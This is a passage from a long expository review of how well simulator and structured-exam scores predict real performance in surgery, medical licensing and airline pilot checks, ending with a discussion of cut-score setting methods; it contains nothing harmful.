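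0.51 × 0.54 = 0.28

This is close to the 0.24 that Brydges and colleagues found directly, which makes the argument look better than it is. Without that assumption, two correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ only confine the third to the range

*r*₁ × *r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²) × (1 − *r*₂²))

Here the range is −0.45 to almost 1. The two studies are therefore compatible with the safest surgeons getting the highest simulator scores, and also with more dangerous surgeons tending to score higher, although the lower end of the range is unlikely in practice.

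The studies also differ on the points that Reynolds asks analysts to check. Most of the simulator studies included trainees doing various procedures, while the Illinois surgeons were in independent practice and each sent a video of one operation. Observers in the simulator studies judged performance on patients in many different ways, so they may not have measured what the ten peers rated in the Illinois videos. The outcomes also differ, since the 0.54 concerns each surgeon's complication rate over many operations. Even a smaller mismatch can matter. The sleeve gastrectomy result involved the same surgeons and another operation for obesity, but the ratings still did not carry over.

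To find out whether simulator scores predict complications, researchers could test surgeons on a simulator, rate several of their operations and follow their patients. They would need about 100 surgeons, five times as many as in the Michigan study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28 between simulator score and complication rate. A body that certifies practicing surgeons could rate videos of their operations instead of using a simulator, but a hospital deciding whether a resident may operate for the first time has no such videos to rate.

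## Structured clinical examinations and later practice

A licensing body makes a far broader prediction than a hospital deciding who may operate. A score on a gallbladder simulator has to predict performance in one operation, often within months. A medical licence lets a doctor treat almost any complaint for decades, and licensing bodies have granted it partly on the basis of a few hours of examination with actors playing patients.

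American examiners originally used real patients. Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody (2021), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, describe a 1916 exam in which each candidate examined three hospital patients. By the late 1950s, researchers had found that results on the bedside exam depended more on the examiner than on the candidate, and the National Board of Medical Examiners dropped it in 1964. Standardized patients let examiners test every candidate on the same cases and use more cases. According to *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions*, Canada introduced a licensing exam with standardized patients in 1992, and the United States followed in 2004.

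*Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes the American exam, which had 12 stations of 15 minutes each, or three hours in total. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day on 200 days a year will see 120,000 in a 30-year career. Many of them will have problems that the exam didn't cover, and the doctor will learn new skills and lose old ones over that time. Doctors also might not use the skills they still have. The Dutch general practitioners whom actors visited unannounced did much less at work than in the exam.

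### Complaints against Canadian doctors

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) reported the best-known test of this prediction in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*. They followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. The exam had 20 cases. Physician examiners used checklists to score history taking and physical examination, and candidates wrote short answers about how they would diagnose and treat the patient. Only three or four cases, such as advising an adolescent about birth control, counted towards the communication score.

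The researchers then counted the patient complaints that provincial regulators had investigated and accepted as valid. Over an average of 6.5 years in practice, 17.1% of the doctors had at least one such complaint. The table shows how many times higher the complaint rate was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower, adjusted for sex, specialty, province and training abroad.

| Score | Relative complaint rate | 95% confidence interval |
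|---|---|---|
| Clinical exam, total | 1.19 | 1.00 to 1.42 |
| – communication | 1.38 | 1.18 to 1.61 |
| – history and physical examination | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.16 |
| – problem solving | 1.02 | 0.88 to 1.19 |
| Written exam, total | 1.39 | 1.14 to 1.70 |
| – multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.50 |
| – clinical decision-making | 1.51 | 1.25 to 1.84 |

Communication scores predicted complaints even after adjustment for the written decision-making score, with a relative rate of 1.32. But the clinical exam's total score predicted complaints only about half as strongly as the written exam's total. Neither the combined score for history taking and physical examination nor the problem-solving score predicted complaints, although these two parts of the clinical exam most closely resemble a medical examination. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the decision-making questions predicted complaints better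 because the question writers had concentrated on the points in a case where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes.

The communication result is more useful for describing a group than for judging one doctor. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. But the 853 doctors in the bottom quarter had only 236 complaints between them, so at least 72% of them had none. Two-thirds of all complaints concerned doctors in the other three quarters. Because complaints are rare, the correlation between a doctor's communication score and number of complaints is only about −0.07.

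A more reliable exam would probably have predicted later practice more strongly. The communication score had an average reliability of 0.41 because it was based on so few cases. If measurement error were the only problem, the relative rate for a perfectly reliable score would be about 1.65 instead of 1.38. The researchers recommended assessing communication in 10 to 14 cases, which would raise reliability to an estimated 0.7 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

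The researchers also couldn't measure how many patients each doctor saw. Busier doctors have more chances to receive a complaint, though this would explain the result only if poor communicators were also busier.

### Prescribing, screening and sanctions

Complaints reflect only part of a doctor's work. *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (2009), by the same group and paid for by the exam's owner, compared scores with how the doctors treated patients in Quebec. A communication score two standard deviations higher was associated with 28% more women receiving a screening mammogram. Patients with poorly controlled asthma were 12% more likely to use inhaled steroids. Among patients who had stayed on new blood pressure drugs for two months, 20% fewer stopped taking them over the next four months.

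Other results were null or in the wrong direction. Neither exam predicted whether doctors chose cost-effective blood pressure drugs, and only the written decision-making score predicted fewer emergency visits for asthma. Male doctors with higher scores on either exam prescribed more antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat. Tamblyn and colleagues report that communication scores were related to six of 12 outcomes, but that count appears to include the antibiotic result. Of the 105 associations they published, about 30 were statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance. The exam scores were therefore probably related to some aspects of later practice, though the associations overlap too much to count as 30 independent findings.

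British researchers have used a rarer and more serious outcome, sanctions by the General Medical Council. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018) linked sanctions to poor performance in the exams that qualify general practitioners and hospital physicians, in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. One of these exams, which 17,365 doctors had taken, lasts three hours and uses actors at 13 stations. Doctors at the 2.5th percentile were about 12 times as likely to receive a sanction as those at the 97.5th. Clinical exams predicted sanctions significantly better than written ones, the opposite of what the total scores showed in Canada.

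Even with a ratio of 12, most low scorers have clean records. If the average candidate has a 0.5% chance of a sanction, a candidate at the 2.5th percentile has a chance of about 1.7%. The link may also have little to do with clinical skill. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that whatever helps people study and practise medicine well also helps them behave well. *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates* (Tiffin, Paton and colleagues, 2017) found that lower scores on a 14-station OSCE predicted sanctions in a cohort of 27,330 doctors trained outside Europe, but only 12 doctors had been sanctioned for purely clinical reasons. An exam may therefore predict sanctions even if its physical examination stations measure nothing that matters to patients.

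*Are the General Medical Council's Tests of Competence fair* reports that 95 doctors already under investigation scored 1.53 standard deviations below volunteers on an OSCE, but only 0.21 below on a knowledge test. This is consistent with clinical exams measuring something that written ones miss. However, as in an expert–novice comparison, the groups may differ in other ways, since doctors under investigation may also be anxious or out of practice.

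### Three less favourable comparisons

Canadian researchers evaluated all four of Kane's inferences for a simulation exam that certifies paramedics. Raters agreed well, the stations covered most of the required skills, and reliability across stations was good. But scores correlated only weakly with the errors paramedics made with patients. The researchers counted the low error rate in practice as support for the implications inference. That seems generous, because the rate might have been just as low without the exam. The weak correlations may partly reflect how rare the errors were, but the exam still lacks a demonstrated link to practice.

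Australia has compared simulated patients with real ones more directly. Physiotherapists who trained abroad used to qualify by treating three hospital patients in front of examiners. Moss, Barnett-Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia*, had 25 candidates take both this exam and a version with actors, in random order. Pass–fail results agreed in 73.4% of cases, and total scores correlated at 0.51. In a larger study, 144 candidates took three simulated assessments and one with a real patient. Agreement fell to 58.3% and the correlation to 0.28. The published percentages imply these numbers of candidates:

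| | Passed with a real patient | Failed with a real patient |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with an actor | 42 | 22 |
| Failed with an actor | 38 | 42 |

Two unrelated exams with these pass rates would give the same result for 49% of candidates. Agreement in the larger study was not much better than that, though Moss and colleagues call the agreement good. About a third of the candidates who passed with an actor failed with a patient.

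These disagreements don't show that actors make a worse exam, because each comparison set one case against one other case, and case specificity alone would produce many disagreements. Two assessments with real patients might have agreed no more often. The first study included three assessments with real patients per candidate, and reporting how often those agreed with one another would have given a rough baseline. Both versions were also exams, so neither shows how the physiotherapists treat patients when nobody is marking them. The Australian Physiotherapy Council switched entirely to simulation in April 2019, and waiting times fell from over a year to under two months. The shorter wait is a good practical reason for the change, and the actors' cases also matched the required standard better.

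Diagnostic skill in the trauma-triage simulation correlated with skill in practice only among physicians who saw many severe injuries. Among the others, the correlation was −0.26, with a confidence interval (−0.87 to 0.50) too wide to show even the direction of the relationship. Mohan and colleagues had planned to recruit 64 physicians and fell well short. Physicians who see fewer than ten severe injuries a year also make too few decisions for researchers to judge their skill accurately. The simulation's design may have contributed too. To let physicians work faster, the researchers had cut the options for managing a patient from 250 in earlier versions to 25, and they suspect that this made transferring a patient too easy. They conclude that the simulation can't yet replace assessment at work.

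### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

Step 2 Clinical Skills, part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), was meant to ensure that doctors entering specialist training could gather information from patients, reason about it and communicate. *Making the grade* explains that candidates had to pass three components separately: the clinical encounter with its written notes, communication, and spoken English. By 2020 the fee was $1,300 for American graduates and $1,600 for others, and candidates also had to travel to one of six cities. *USMLE® Step 2 CS and COMLEX-USA® Level 2-PE Canceled*, a page from the medical education company Osmosis, puts pass rates above 90%.

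The sponsors suspended the exam in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They planned to bring back an improved version, possibly online, within 12 to 18 months, but in January 2021 they announced that they had dropped the plan (USMLE, 2021). In a USMLE podcast (2021), officials described problems with internet connections, supervision and equal access. One said that "no one single factor" led to the decision, and named the pandemic, cost and perceptions of the exam's value among the causes. The officials did not report finding that scores failed to predict practice.

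Critics had long argued that the evidence that the exam predicted later performance was weak. Tsichlis and colleagues cite two studies by the exam's co-sponsor in which communication and data-interpretation scores correlated modestly with ratings of residents, and say that data-gathering scores did not. Wakeford and colleagues, however, cite a study in which data-gathering scores did predict supervisors' ratings. Students received almost no feedback, and many thought the exam duplicated tests at their own schools. In *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* (Mitchell, 2021), a student representative says that students already felt adequately tested.

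A further criticism is weaker because it relies on similar pass rates, and two exams can each fail 5% of candidates without failing any of the same people. After the clinical exam ended, foreign graduates had to take an English test for health workers, and its pass rates were similar to the clinical exam's. Tsichlis and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinical exam had mostly tested English.

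Defenders of the exam reply that it changed what schools taught. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* argues that it pushed schools and students to take clinical skills seriously and provided a national standard. A national exam also checks schools that might be reluctant to fail their own students. These are reasonable arguments for having some exam, but they don't show that this exam correctly identified who should pass.

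The exam's cost was a strong reason to end it. But the claim that it measured nothing useful was not well supported, because communication scores on the Canadian exam, which had a similar format, predicted complaints.

### A test that almost everyone passes

A high pass rate is not evidence that scores fail to predict practice. Suppose 1,000 candidates take an exam, and the 50 least skilled are unsafe. The table compares three exams, assuming for the second that scores and skill follow a bell curve.

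| Exam | Candidates who fail | Unsafe candidates who fail (of 50) | Safe candidates who fail (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unrelated to skill, 30% fail | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Scores correlate with skill at 0.3, 5% fail | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| Scores rank skill perfectly, 2% fail | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The first exam looks demanding, but it passes and fails candidates at random, so no change to its pass mark would fix it. The third exam passes 98% of candidates. Everyone it fails is unsafe, but so are 30 of the candidates it passes. A licensing body could improve this exam by raising the pass mark.

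Passing nearly everyone discards information, as it does in pilot training. Only 6.7% of the Canadian cohort failed at the first attempt, but the complaint rate fell steadily as communication scores rose, with no apparent threshold. The American exam reported only a pass or a fail, so hospitals choosing residents could not use any other information the scores contained.

Critics estimated that the American exam cost more than $1.1 million for each American student who failed it more than once. This is a serious objection to the price, but it is weak evidence about whether the exam identified the right students. Better evidence comes from Tsichlis and colleagues, who observed that the vast majority of those who failed once passed the next time without further preparation. Many of the first failures were therefore probably due to bad luck with the cases or the actors.

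Pass rates also leave out people who never take the exam. From 1998, only foreign graduates had to take an earlier American version, and 97% of those who took it passed. But almost three times as many foreign graduates took the first licensing exam in the two years before this requirement began as in the two years after. Some of those who stayed away may have lacked the skills to pass, and others may have been good doctors who couldn't afford the exam fee and the flight.

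## Simulator checks and competency assessment of airline pilots

Airline pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers, whereas doctors who passed Step 2 Clinical Skills never had to take it again. Under the US rules, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, captains must have passed a proficiency check on the type of aircraft they fly within the past 12 months, and completed either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six. Co-pilots can meet their requirements with simulator courses alone.

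An FAA inspector or a check pilot may grade the check. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes check pilots as experienced pilots whom the agency has approved to evaluate others. Check pilots decide whether a pilot may leave training and, at later checks, whether the pilot still meets the standard.

### What happens in a check

CustomsMobile's *Appendix F to Part 121* lists the contents of the check. The table gives the main ones.

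| Part of the check | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| Before the flight | Answers questions about the aircraft's systems and emergency procedures, and inspects the aircraft or pictures of it |
| Take-off | Takes off normally, in a crosswind, on instruments, and with an engine failing just after it is too late to stop |
| Approach | Flies instrument approaches with all engines working and with one failed, and breaks off at least one to climb away |
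| Handling | Turns steeply in each direction, and recovers at the first warning of a stall |
| Landing | Lands normally, in a crosswind, and with half the engines failed |
| Emergencies | Deals with as many as the examiner thinks necessary, such as fire, smoke or loss of cabin pressure |

The examiner can waive some items for a pilot who is already qualified on the aircraft. Pilots must show good judgement throughout, including in situations that have no set procedure.

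If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner can give extra training during the check and ask the pilot to repeat it. If the pilot still can't do it, the airline must not use that pilot until they pass a check. This is sensible for an airline, which wants competent pilots rather than a record of first attempts. But it makes the results less useful for research, because a pilot who needed coaching on two manoeuvres can get the same pass as one who flew everything well the first time.

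The FAA also approves the simulator. CustomsMobile's *Appendix H to Part 121* sets out when a device approved at Level B, C or D can replace the aircraft. Approval depends largely on whether the device responds to the controls as the real aircraft does. It therefore supports one assumption in the extrapolation inference, that the simulator is close enough to the aircraft. It is not evidence about the grades, because it does not depend on how examiners assign them.

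### From manoeuvres to competencies

Traditional checks focused on precise flying. Baker and Dismukes (2002), in *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues*, give the example of a steep turn in which the pilot must hold altitude to within 100 feet and airspeed to within 5 knots. A crew can meet such limits on every manoeuvre and still run short of fuel because neither pilot mentioned that it was low.

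In the 1990s the FAA introduced the Advanced Qualification Program, under which airlines set explicit performance objectives and collect data on whether pilots meet them. Crews fly a complete simulated flight, called a line operational evaluation, which its designers divide into "event sets". Each event set begins with a trigger, such as a nose wheel that won't retract after take-off. The instructor grades technical performance and crew resource management, which is how pilots share tasks, communicate and make decisions.

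Baker and Dismukes reproduce a grade sheet for an oil-filter warning. The instructor marks whether the crew performed, partly performed or did not perform each of four teamwork behaviours, such as gathering information before deciding on a plan. Each technical item gets one of four grades, from "repeat" to "excellent". The instructor then grades the crew on the whole event set, and each pilot on the whole flight.

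The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, went further in its 2013 manual on evidence-based training, Doc 9995, which organised recurrent training around eight competencies instead of a fixed list of manoeuvres. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept these eight and added application of knowledge, according to its *Appendix to Opinion No 08/2019 (A)* (2019). An EU regulation of December 2020 introduced the present rules, and EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/002/R* (2021) accompanies the guidance for that regulation. The examples in the table are illustrations, not official wording.

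| Competency | What an instructor might look for |
|---|---|
| Application of knowledge | Knows what else stops working when a hydraulic system fails |
| Application of procedures and compliance with regulations | Uses the right checklist and finishes it |
| Communication | Tells air traffic control clearly what the aircraft needs |
| Flight path management, automation | Notices that the autopilot is in the wrong mode |
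| Flight path management, manual control | Holds speed and height by hand after an engine fails |
| Leadership and teamwork | Asks for the other pilot's view before diverting |
| Problem solving and decision making | Compares several airports before choosing one |
| Situation awareness and management of information | Sees that the weather ahead is getting worse |
| Workload management | Delays a routine call until the aircraft is under control |

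Each competency has a list of observable behaviours. COPAC (2026), the professional body for airline pilots in Spain, reprints 11 for leadership and teamwork, such as considering other people's input, giving direction when required and carrying out instructions.

The UK CAA's *AMC4 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*, the British regulator's version of the European guidance, has instructors grade pilots on how many of these behaviours they showed when required, how often they showed them, and how well they managed threats and errors. A grade of 1 means the pilot is not competent and can't fly passengers. A 2 is the minimum acceptable grade and may lead to extra training, and a 3 is the normal standard. Under the UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*, a pilot must always show almost all of the behaviours to a high standard to earn a 5 for procedures.

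The words "when required" leave the instructor to judge how often a behaviour was needed. Suppose a captain consults the co-pilot twice during a simulated flight. An instructor who thinks consultation was needed three times will conclude that the captain usually consults when required, while one who thinks it was needed five times will conclude that the captain usually doesn't. Including the outcome in the grade also makes the grade depend partly on luck, since a poor decision sometimes turns out well.

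The evidence in evidence-based training is mainly about what pilots need to practise. Accident and incident reports, recordings from routine flights and earlier training results help set the topics, and airlines can add their own data. If an airline's recordings show that crews often approach too fast after a late change of runway, its next scenario can include one. Choosing scenarios this way provides good content evidence, and is close to the study of the real job that Dai and colleagues want a validity argument to start with. But it doesn't show that pilots who get low grades in that scenario are the ones who approach too fast on real flights.

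### How far instructors agree

A grade can't predict anything unless it depends more on the pilot than on the instructor. In *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues showed 28 instructors a 25-minute video of a crew dealing with an engine failure after take-off, an abandoned approach and a landing with little fuel. The instructors marked whether the crew had performed each of 29 actions, and the researchers compared their marks with the answers the item writers had determined to be correct.

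On average, the instructors' marks correlated with one another at only 0.38 and with the correct answers at 0.47. The marks matched the correct answers 79.6% of the time, but this is the most misleading of the three figures. The crew had performed 23 of the 29 actions, so an instructor who ignored the video and ticked every box would have been right 79.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.45. Goldsmith and colleagues thought the percentage gave a more accurate picture than the correlations, which can be unstable with yes-or-no items.

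The instructors caught 68% of the crew's omissions and marked the other 32% as done. Their overall ratings varied even more. For two of the three event sets, instructors watching the same video gave the crew every grade from unsatisfactory to above average.

These instructors were using the grade sheet for the first time, and some of them misunderstood items or were confused by its two-point scale. Agreement might well improve with practice. But they only had to watch, while in a real session the instructor also runs the simulator and plays air traffic control. Goldsmith and colleagues noticed that each instructor's overall ratings were consistent with that instructor's item-by-item marks, which suggests that the instructors had really seen the performance differently.

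Repeated checks catch some of the omissions that a single examiner misses. If a pilot leaves out a required action at every check, and each examiner independently has a 32% chance of missing it, the chance that three in a row miss it is about 3%. But examiners tend to overlook the same things. On one item, about using automation to reduce workload, 64% of the instructors gave the crew credit for something it hadn't done. At that rate, three examiners in a row would miss the omission about 26% of the time.

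In a 2002 paper that Baker and Dismukes describe as conceptual rather than a report of new data, Goldsmith and Johnson argued that airlines should train instructors to grade accurately, as measured against a reference grade, rather than to agree with each other, because instructors can agree on a wrong grade. Accurate instructors will also agree with one another, so training for accuracy produces agreement as well, provided that the airline's reference grades are sound.

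Agreement also depends on what instructors grade. In *The reliability of instructor evaluations of crew performance*, Brannick, Prince and Salas (2002) had two trained instructors rate 45 helicopter crews in a full-motion simulator. The instructors agreed well about how crews responded to events in the scenario but poorly about crew resource management. Technical grades still need checking. George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* notes that the difficulties of measuring crew resource management fairly and accurately also arise with technical performance.

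Evidence that training makes instructors more accurate is limited, even though the Advanced Qualification Program requires such training. New instructors who have just taken the same class seem to grade fairly consistently, but that doesn't show whether they still do a year later or whether they agree with instructors from another class. Brannick, Prince and Salas had no untrained instructors for comparison, and Goldsmith and colleagues didn't test training. Baker and Dismukes report that structured grade sheets have improved accuracy, but that in other fields such sheets were not enough without explicit training for raters.

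Timothy Mavin, Wolff-Michael Roth and David Weber have questioned whether disagreement between raters is a fault. In the first part of *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots rated performances on six criteria, and the ratings varied considerably between flight examiners, captains and first officers. In the second part, 18 pilots worked in pairs and talked through their ratings. *Peer Assessment of Aviation Performance* (2015) describes a similar exercise with 18 pilots, in which pairs noticed different facts about the same captain and gave different weight to the same events. In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?* (2013), Weber, Roth and colleagues found that some pairs of captains gave much the same reasons for different grades.

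The researchers conclude, plausibly, that assessors often have good reasons for disagreeing. One examiner may focus on a captain's rushed briefing and another on how well the captain then flew, and a debriefing that covered both would be more useful to the captain than one that covered only what every examiner had noticed. But a pilot who fails a check will find little comfort in the examiner's good reasons if another examiner would have had equally good reasons to pass them. If assessors notice different things, the remedy is to use more than one, which airlines can do cheaply by sending pilots to a different examiner each time.

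European rules now require airlines with evidence-based training programmes to monitor how closely instructors' grades agree, which the rules call concordance. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) recommends testing instructors on reference videos that, within three years, cover every competency at two or more levels. It lists kappa among the suitable statistics but sets no minimum. It also warns that an instructor whose grades look harsh may be teaching weaker pilots. Reference videos avoid this problem because every instructor grades the same performance.

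Another limitation of grades from everyday sessions is that few of them are 1s or 2s. Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues (2024), in *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, a report for EASA, say that the main risk lies in these two grades, because they decide who stops flying and who gets more training. Because instructors give them so rarely, Ramsdale and colleagues advise airlines to analyse grades 3 and 4 and infer from those how instructors use the rest of the scale. This inference is weak, because two instructors may agree perfectly about the difference between normal and good flying and still disagree about what is unsafe. An airline that wants to know whether its instructors would fail the same pilots has to show them videos of pilots who ought to fail.

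### From the simulator to the aircraft

Pilots who have practised in a simulator generally need less time in the aircraft to reach the same standard. As with surgeons, this shows that the practice helps, but it does not establish that those with the highest simulator grades perform best in the aircraft.

The same distinction applies to the debate over simulator motion. Pooled results suggest that motion helps beginners learn to control an unstable aircraft, but they show little sign of a benefit for experienced pilots practising familiar manoeuvres. Many of these experiments tested people afterwards in a simulator with the motion switched on, not in an aircraft. They also compared average performance after training, but a check needs evidence on whether motion changes who passes. When an engine fails on take-off, some pilots may react to the sideways lurch and others to their instruments.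 A simulator without motion would put the first group at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in flight.

Airlines can compare simulator grades with daily work more easily than hospitals can, because aircraft record extensive data on each flight. Captains must also pass a yearly line check, in which a check pilot watches at least one normal flight. Even so, published comparisons of simulator grades with line checks or flight data are hard to find.

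A line check would be a poor criterion for validating simulator check grades because it usually covers one uneventful flight, the captain knows someone is watching, and nearly everyone passes. Flight data are more promising, but an airline would need a lot of them. Suppose 3% of approaches are too fast, and pilots' underlying rates vary around this with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Over 200 approaches, chance alone would give a pilot's recorded rate a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If check grades correlated at 0.3 with the underlying rates, the observed correlation would be only about 0.19 after a year of 200 approaches per pilot, and about 0.25 after three years. The airline would also have to work out which pilot was flying each approach, and persuade its pilots to let it link their recordings to their grades.

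Even a good result would cover only ordinary flying. Much of the proficiency check concerns events that most pilots will never face in an aircraft, such as an engine failure at the most critical point of take-off. Real flights can't supply criterion data for those events, so the validity argument has to rest on how closely the simulated event matches the real one.

### Stalls

That argument fails where the simulator doesn't match the aircraft. A simulator's flight model is based largely on measurements of the real aircraft, most of them taken in normal flight. For a long time manufacturers had little data from beyond the stall, where the airflow over the wings breaks up and the aircraft may shake, drop a wing or respond sluggishly to the controls. As a result, simulators often made a full stall milder and easier to control than it is in the real aircraft.

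If an aircraft rolls sharply to one side as it stalls, but the simulator sinks with its wings level, a pilot who recovers smoothly in the simulator has not shown that they can handle the roll. The technique that earned a good grade might even make the roll worse. More examiners, more attempts and better agreement between examiners would not help, because the simulator does not reproduce the aircraft's stall.

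In the US, an FAA (2013) rule added "extended envelope" training, which takes pilots beyond normal flight conditions. The FAA later revised its simulator standards to require better stall models in the devices airlines use for this training.

The proficiency check still doesn't include a full stall. The pilot must begin to recover at the first warning, such as a vibrating control column. The standard list has three of these recoveries, one each with the aircraft set up for take-off, cruise and landing, and the examiner may waive two. The rules also forbid airlines from substituting a check for the extended envelope training.

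So a pass shows that the pilot responds correctly to a stall warning, perhaps in only one configuration and usually when expecting it, but not that the pilot could recover from a full stall. The check is reasonable evidence for the narrower claim, although Landman and colleagues' results with surprised pilots are a reason not to extend it to unexpected warnings. Better stall models support a stronger claim about pilots who have completed the extended training, if an instructor grades how they recover. Simulators still can't reproduce the sustained forces of a real recovery or the pilot's knowledge that the danger is real.

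### The argument from the safety record

Many people in aviation would see little practical use in validity arguments for simulator checks. Airlines have checked their pilots in simulators for decades, and flying has become very safe.

But much else changed over the same decades. Engines became more reliable, and aircraft acquired systems that warn crews about high ground and other traffic. Weather forecasts improved, airlines began to analyse flight recordings, and investigators' findings led to new designs and procedures. Suppose five such changes, one of them simulator checks, each cut the risk of an accident by 40%. Together they would cut it by 92%. If the checks had done nothing, the other four would still have cut it by 87%. Both would be large improvements, and nobody could tell from the accident record alone whether the checks had contributed.

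An airline could have a good safety record even if its checks regularly passed pilots who would struggle alone. An airliner has two pilots, and if one misses something, the other or a warning system will often catch it.

The airline safety record is strong evidence that the whole system works, and a regulator would be foolish to abolish one part of it just because nobody has measured that part's contribution. The record also rules out the worst case, in which checks let through more dangerous pilots than the other safeguards could compensate for. But it can't show that a pilot graded 4 is safer than one graded 3, or that the pass mark is set at the right level.

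Checks may also make flying safer even if they do not measure performance very well, because pilots revise their procedures before a check and practise rare emergencies during it. An airline would get these benefits even if examiners assigned grades at random, as long as the pilots did not know.

Airlines are adopting evidence-based training at different times, so researchers could compare changes in common recorded events, such as unstable approaches, between airlines that have switched and similar ones that haven't yet. This would isolate the effect of the new programme much better than the worldwide accident trend can. To learn whether simulator grades are valid, they would still have to compare individual pilots' grades with their later performance in the aircraft.

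## Pass–fail standards and the consequences of testing

Hospitals and airlines usually turn a score into a pass or a fail, so they need a cut score as well as a good test. Even if a lumbar puncture test ranked residents perfectly by skill, the hospital would still not know whether to let the top 90% or only the top 50% perform the procedure on patients, because a ranking doesn't show how much skill is enough.

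*Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods used in medical exams, cites Kane's distinction between a standard and a passing score. The standard is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and the passing score is the point on the test's scale that represents it. A hospital can therefore err by expecting too little of its residents, or by expecting the right amount but choosing a passing score that doesn't represent it.

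A norm-referenced standard compares candidates with one another, for example by failing the bottom tenth every year. A criterion-referenced standard compares each candidate with a fixed level of performance, however many people reach it. An air force with 100 training places can sensibly take the best 100 applicants, but this approach makes little sense for a medical licence. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* points out that a doctor's result would then depend on how other candidates did, and that the exam could not adjust to a stronger or weaker year. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* (2015), which covers specialist exams in the UK, leaves out norm-referenced standards and accepts that a proper process may occasionally fail everyone.

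### Five ways to set a cut score

In the **Angoff method**, judges examine the test rather than candidates' performances. They first agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would do each checklist item correctly. The average of all the estimates is the cut score. If the judges' average estimates for the items on a four-item checklist are 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, the cut score is 70%. In a simpler version, judges answer yes or no to whether the borderline candidate would do each item correctly.

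The cut score depends on how well the judges imagine a borderline candidate, and their estimates can shift. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* describes a panel for Korea's written medical licensing exam whose cut score fell from 67.8% to 61.9% over five rounds. Discussion may give judges good reasons to change an estimate, but it may also lead junior judges to defer to senior ones. *Key challenges for implementing a Canadian-based objective structured clinical examination (OSCE)* recommends that judges state or write down their opinions before the discussion starts.

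The **borderline-group method** uses the scores of real candidates. At each station, the examiner completes the checklist and separately gives a global grade, such as fail, borderline or pass. The cut score is the average checklist score of the candidates graded borderline. This takes little extra work, but there may be so few borderline candidates that one or two unusual scores can move the average.

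**Borderline regression** avoids this problem by using everyone's results. Analysts plot the checklist scores against the global grades, fit a straight line, and read off the checklist score at the borderline grade. Suppose grades run from 1 to 5, "borderline" is grade 2, and the line is

checklist score = 30 + 12 × global grade

The cut score is then 30 + 12 × 2 = 54. Candidates pass or fail on the checklist score alone, so a candidate with a borderline grade and a score of 58 passes the station, while one with a grade of 3 and a score of 52 fails. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* notes that the method needs many candidates to be reliable. With either borderline method, the cut score can be calculated only after the exam.

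In the **contrasting-groups method**, researchers divide test-takers into those who should pass and those who shouldn't, based on either examiners' judgements or the test-takers' experience. They draw a curve of each group's scores and put the cut score where the curves cross. If they group people by experience, the cut score depends on which novices they recruit. For example, if novices average 50, surgeons average 70 and both groups are equally spread out, the curves cross at 60. Recruiting weaker novices who average 40 would lower the cut score to 55, even though operating on patients would require the same skill as before.

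Researchers often apply the contrasting groups method to very small groups. Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018), in *Contrasting groups’ standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, re-examined a colonoscopy test taken by 11 trainees and 10 experienced doctors. In one of the paper's two cases, seven of the experienced doctors failed, while the fitted curve implied that 45% of such doctors would fail in a larger sample. Both figures are alarming, and because the curve is based on the same 10 doctors, it can't show which is closer to the true failure rate.

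The **Hofstee method** is a compromise between norm- and criterion-referencing. Each judge names the lowest and highest acceptable cut scores and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. Analysts average these answers and draw a line from the lowest cut score and highest failure rate to the highest cut score and lowest failure rate. They then plot the percentage of candidates who would fail at each cut score, and set the cut score where this curve meets the line. If the curve misses the line, no cut score satisfies both sets of limits, and the judges have to reconsider them. At first, the Korean judges wanted a cut score between 61.4% and 70.4% and a failure rate between 3.43% and 11.3%. This gave a cut score of 65.0%, which failed 7.92% of candidates.

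### Different methods, different pass rates

*Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods of setting the passing score for one exam. Physiotherapy students helped an actor playing a patient to roll over in bed, sit up and lie down, while an examiner marked a 48-item checklist. The researchers then applied the passing score from each method to the results of an earlier class of 92.

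| Method | Cut score | Students who would have passed (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 91 |
| Patient safety | 85.0% of essential items and 66.1% of the others | 89 |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 66 |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 56 |

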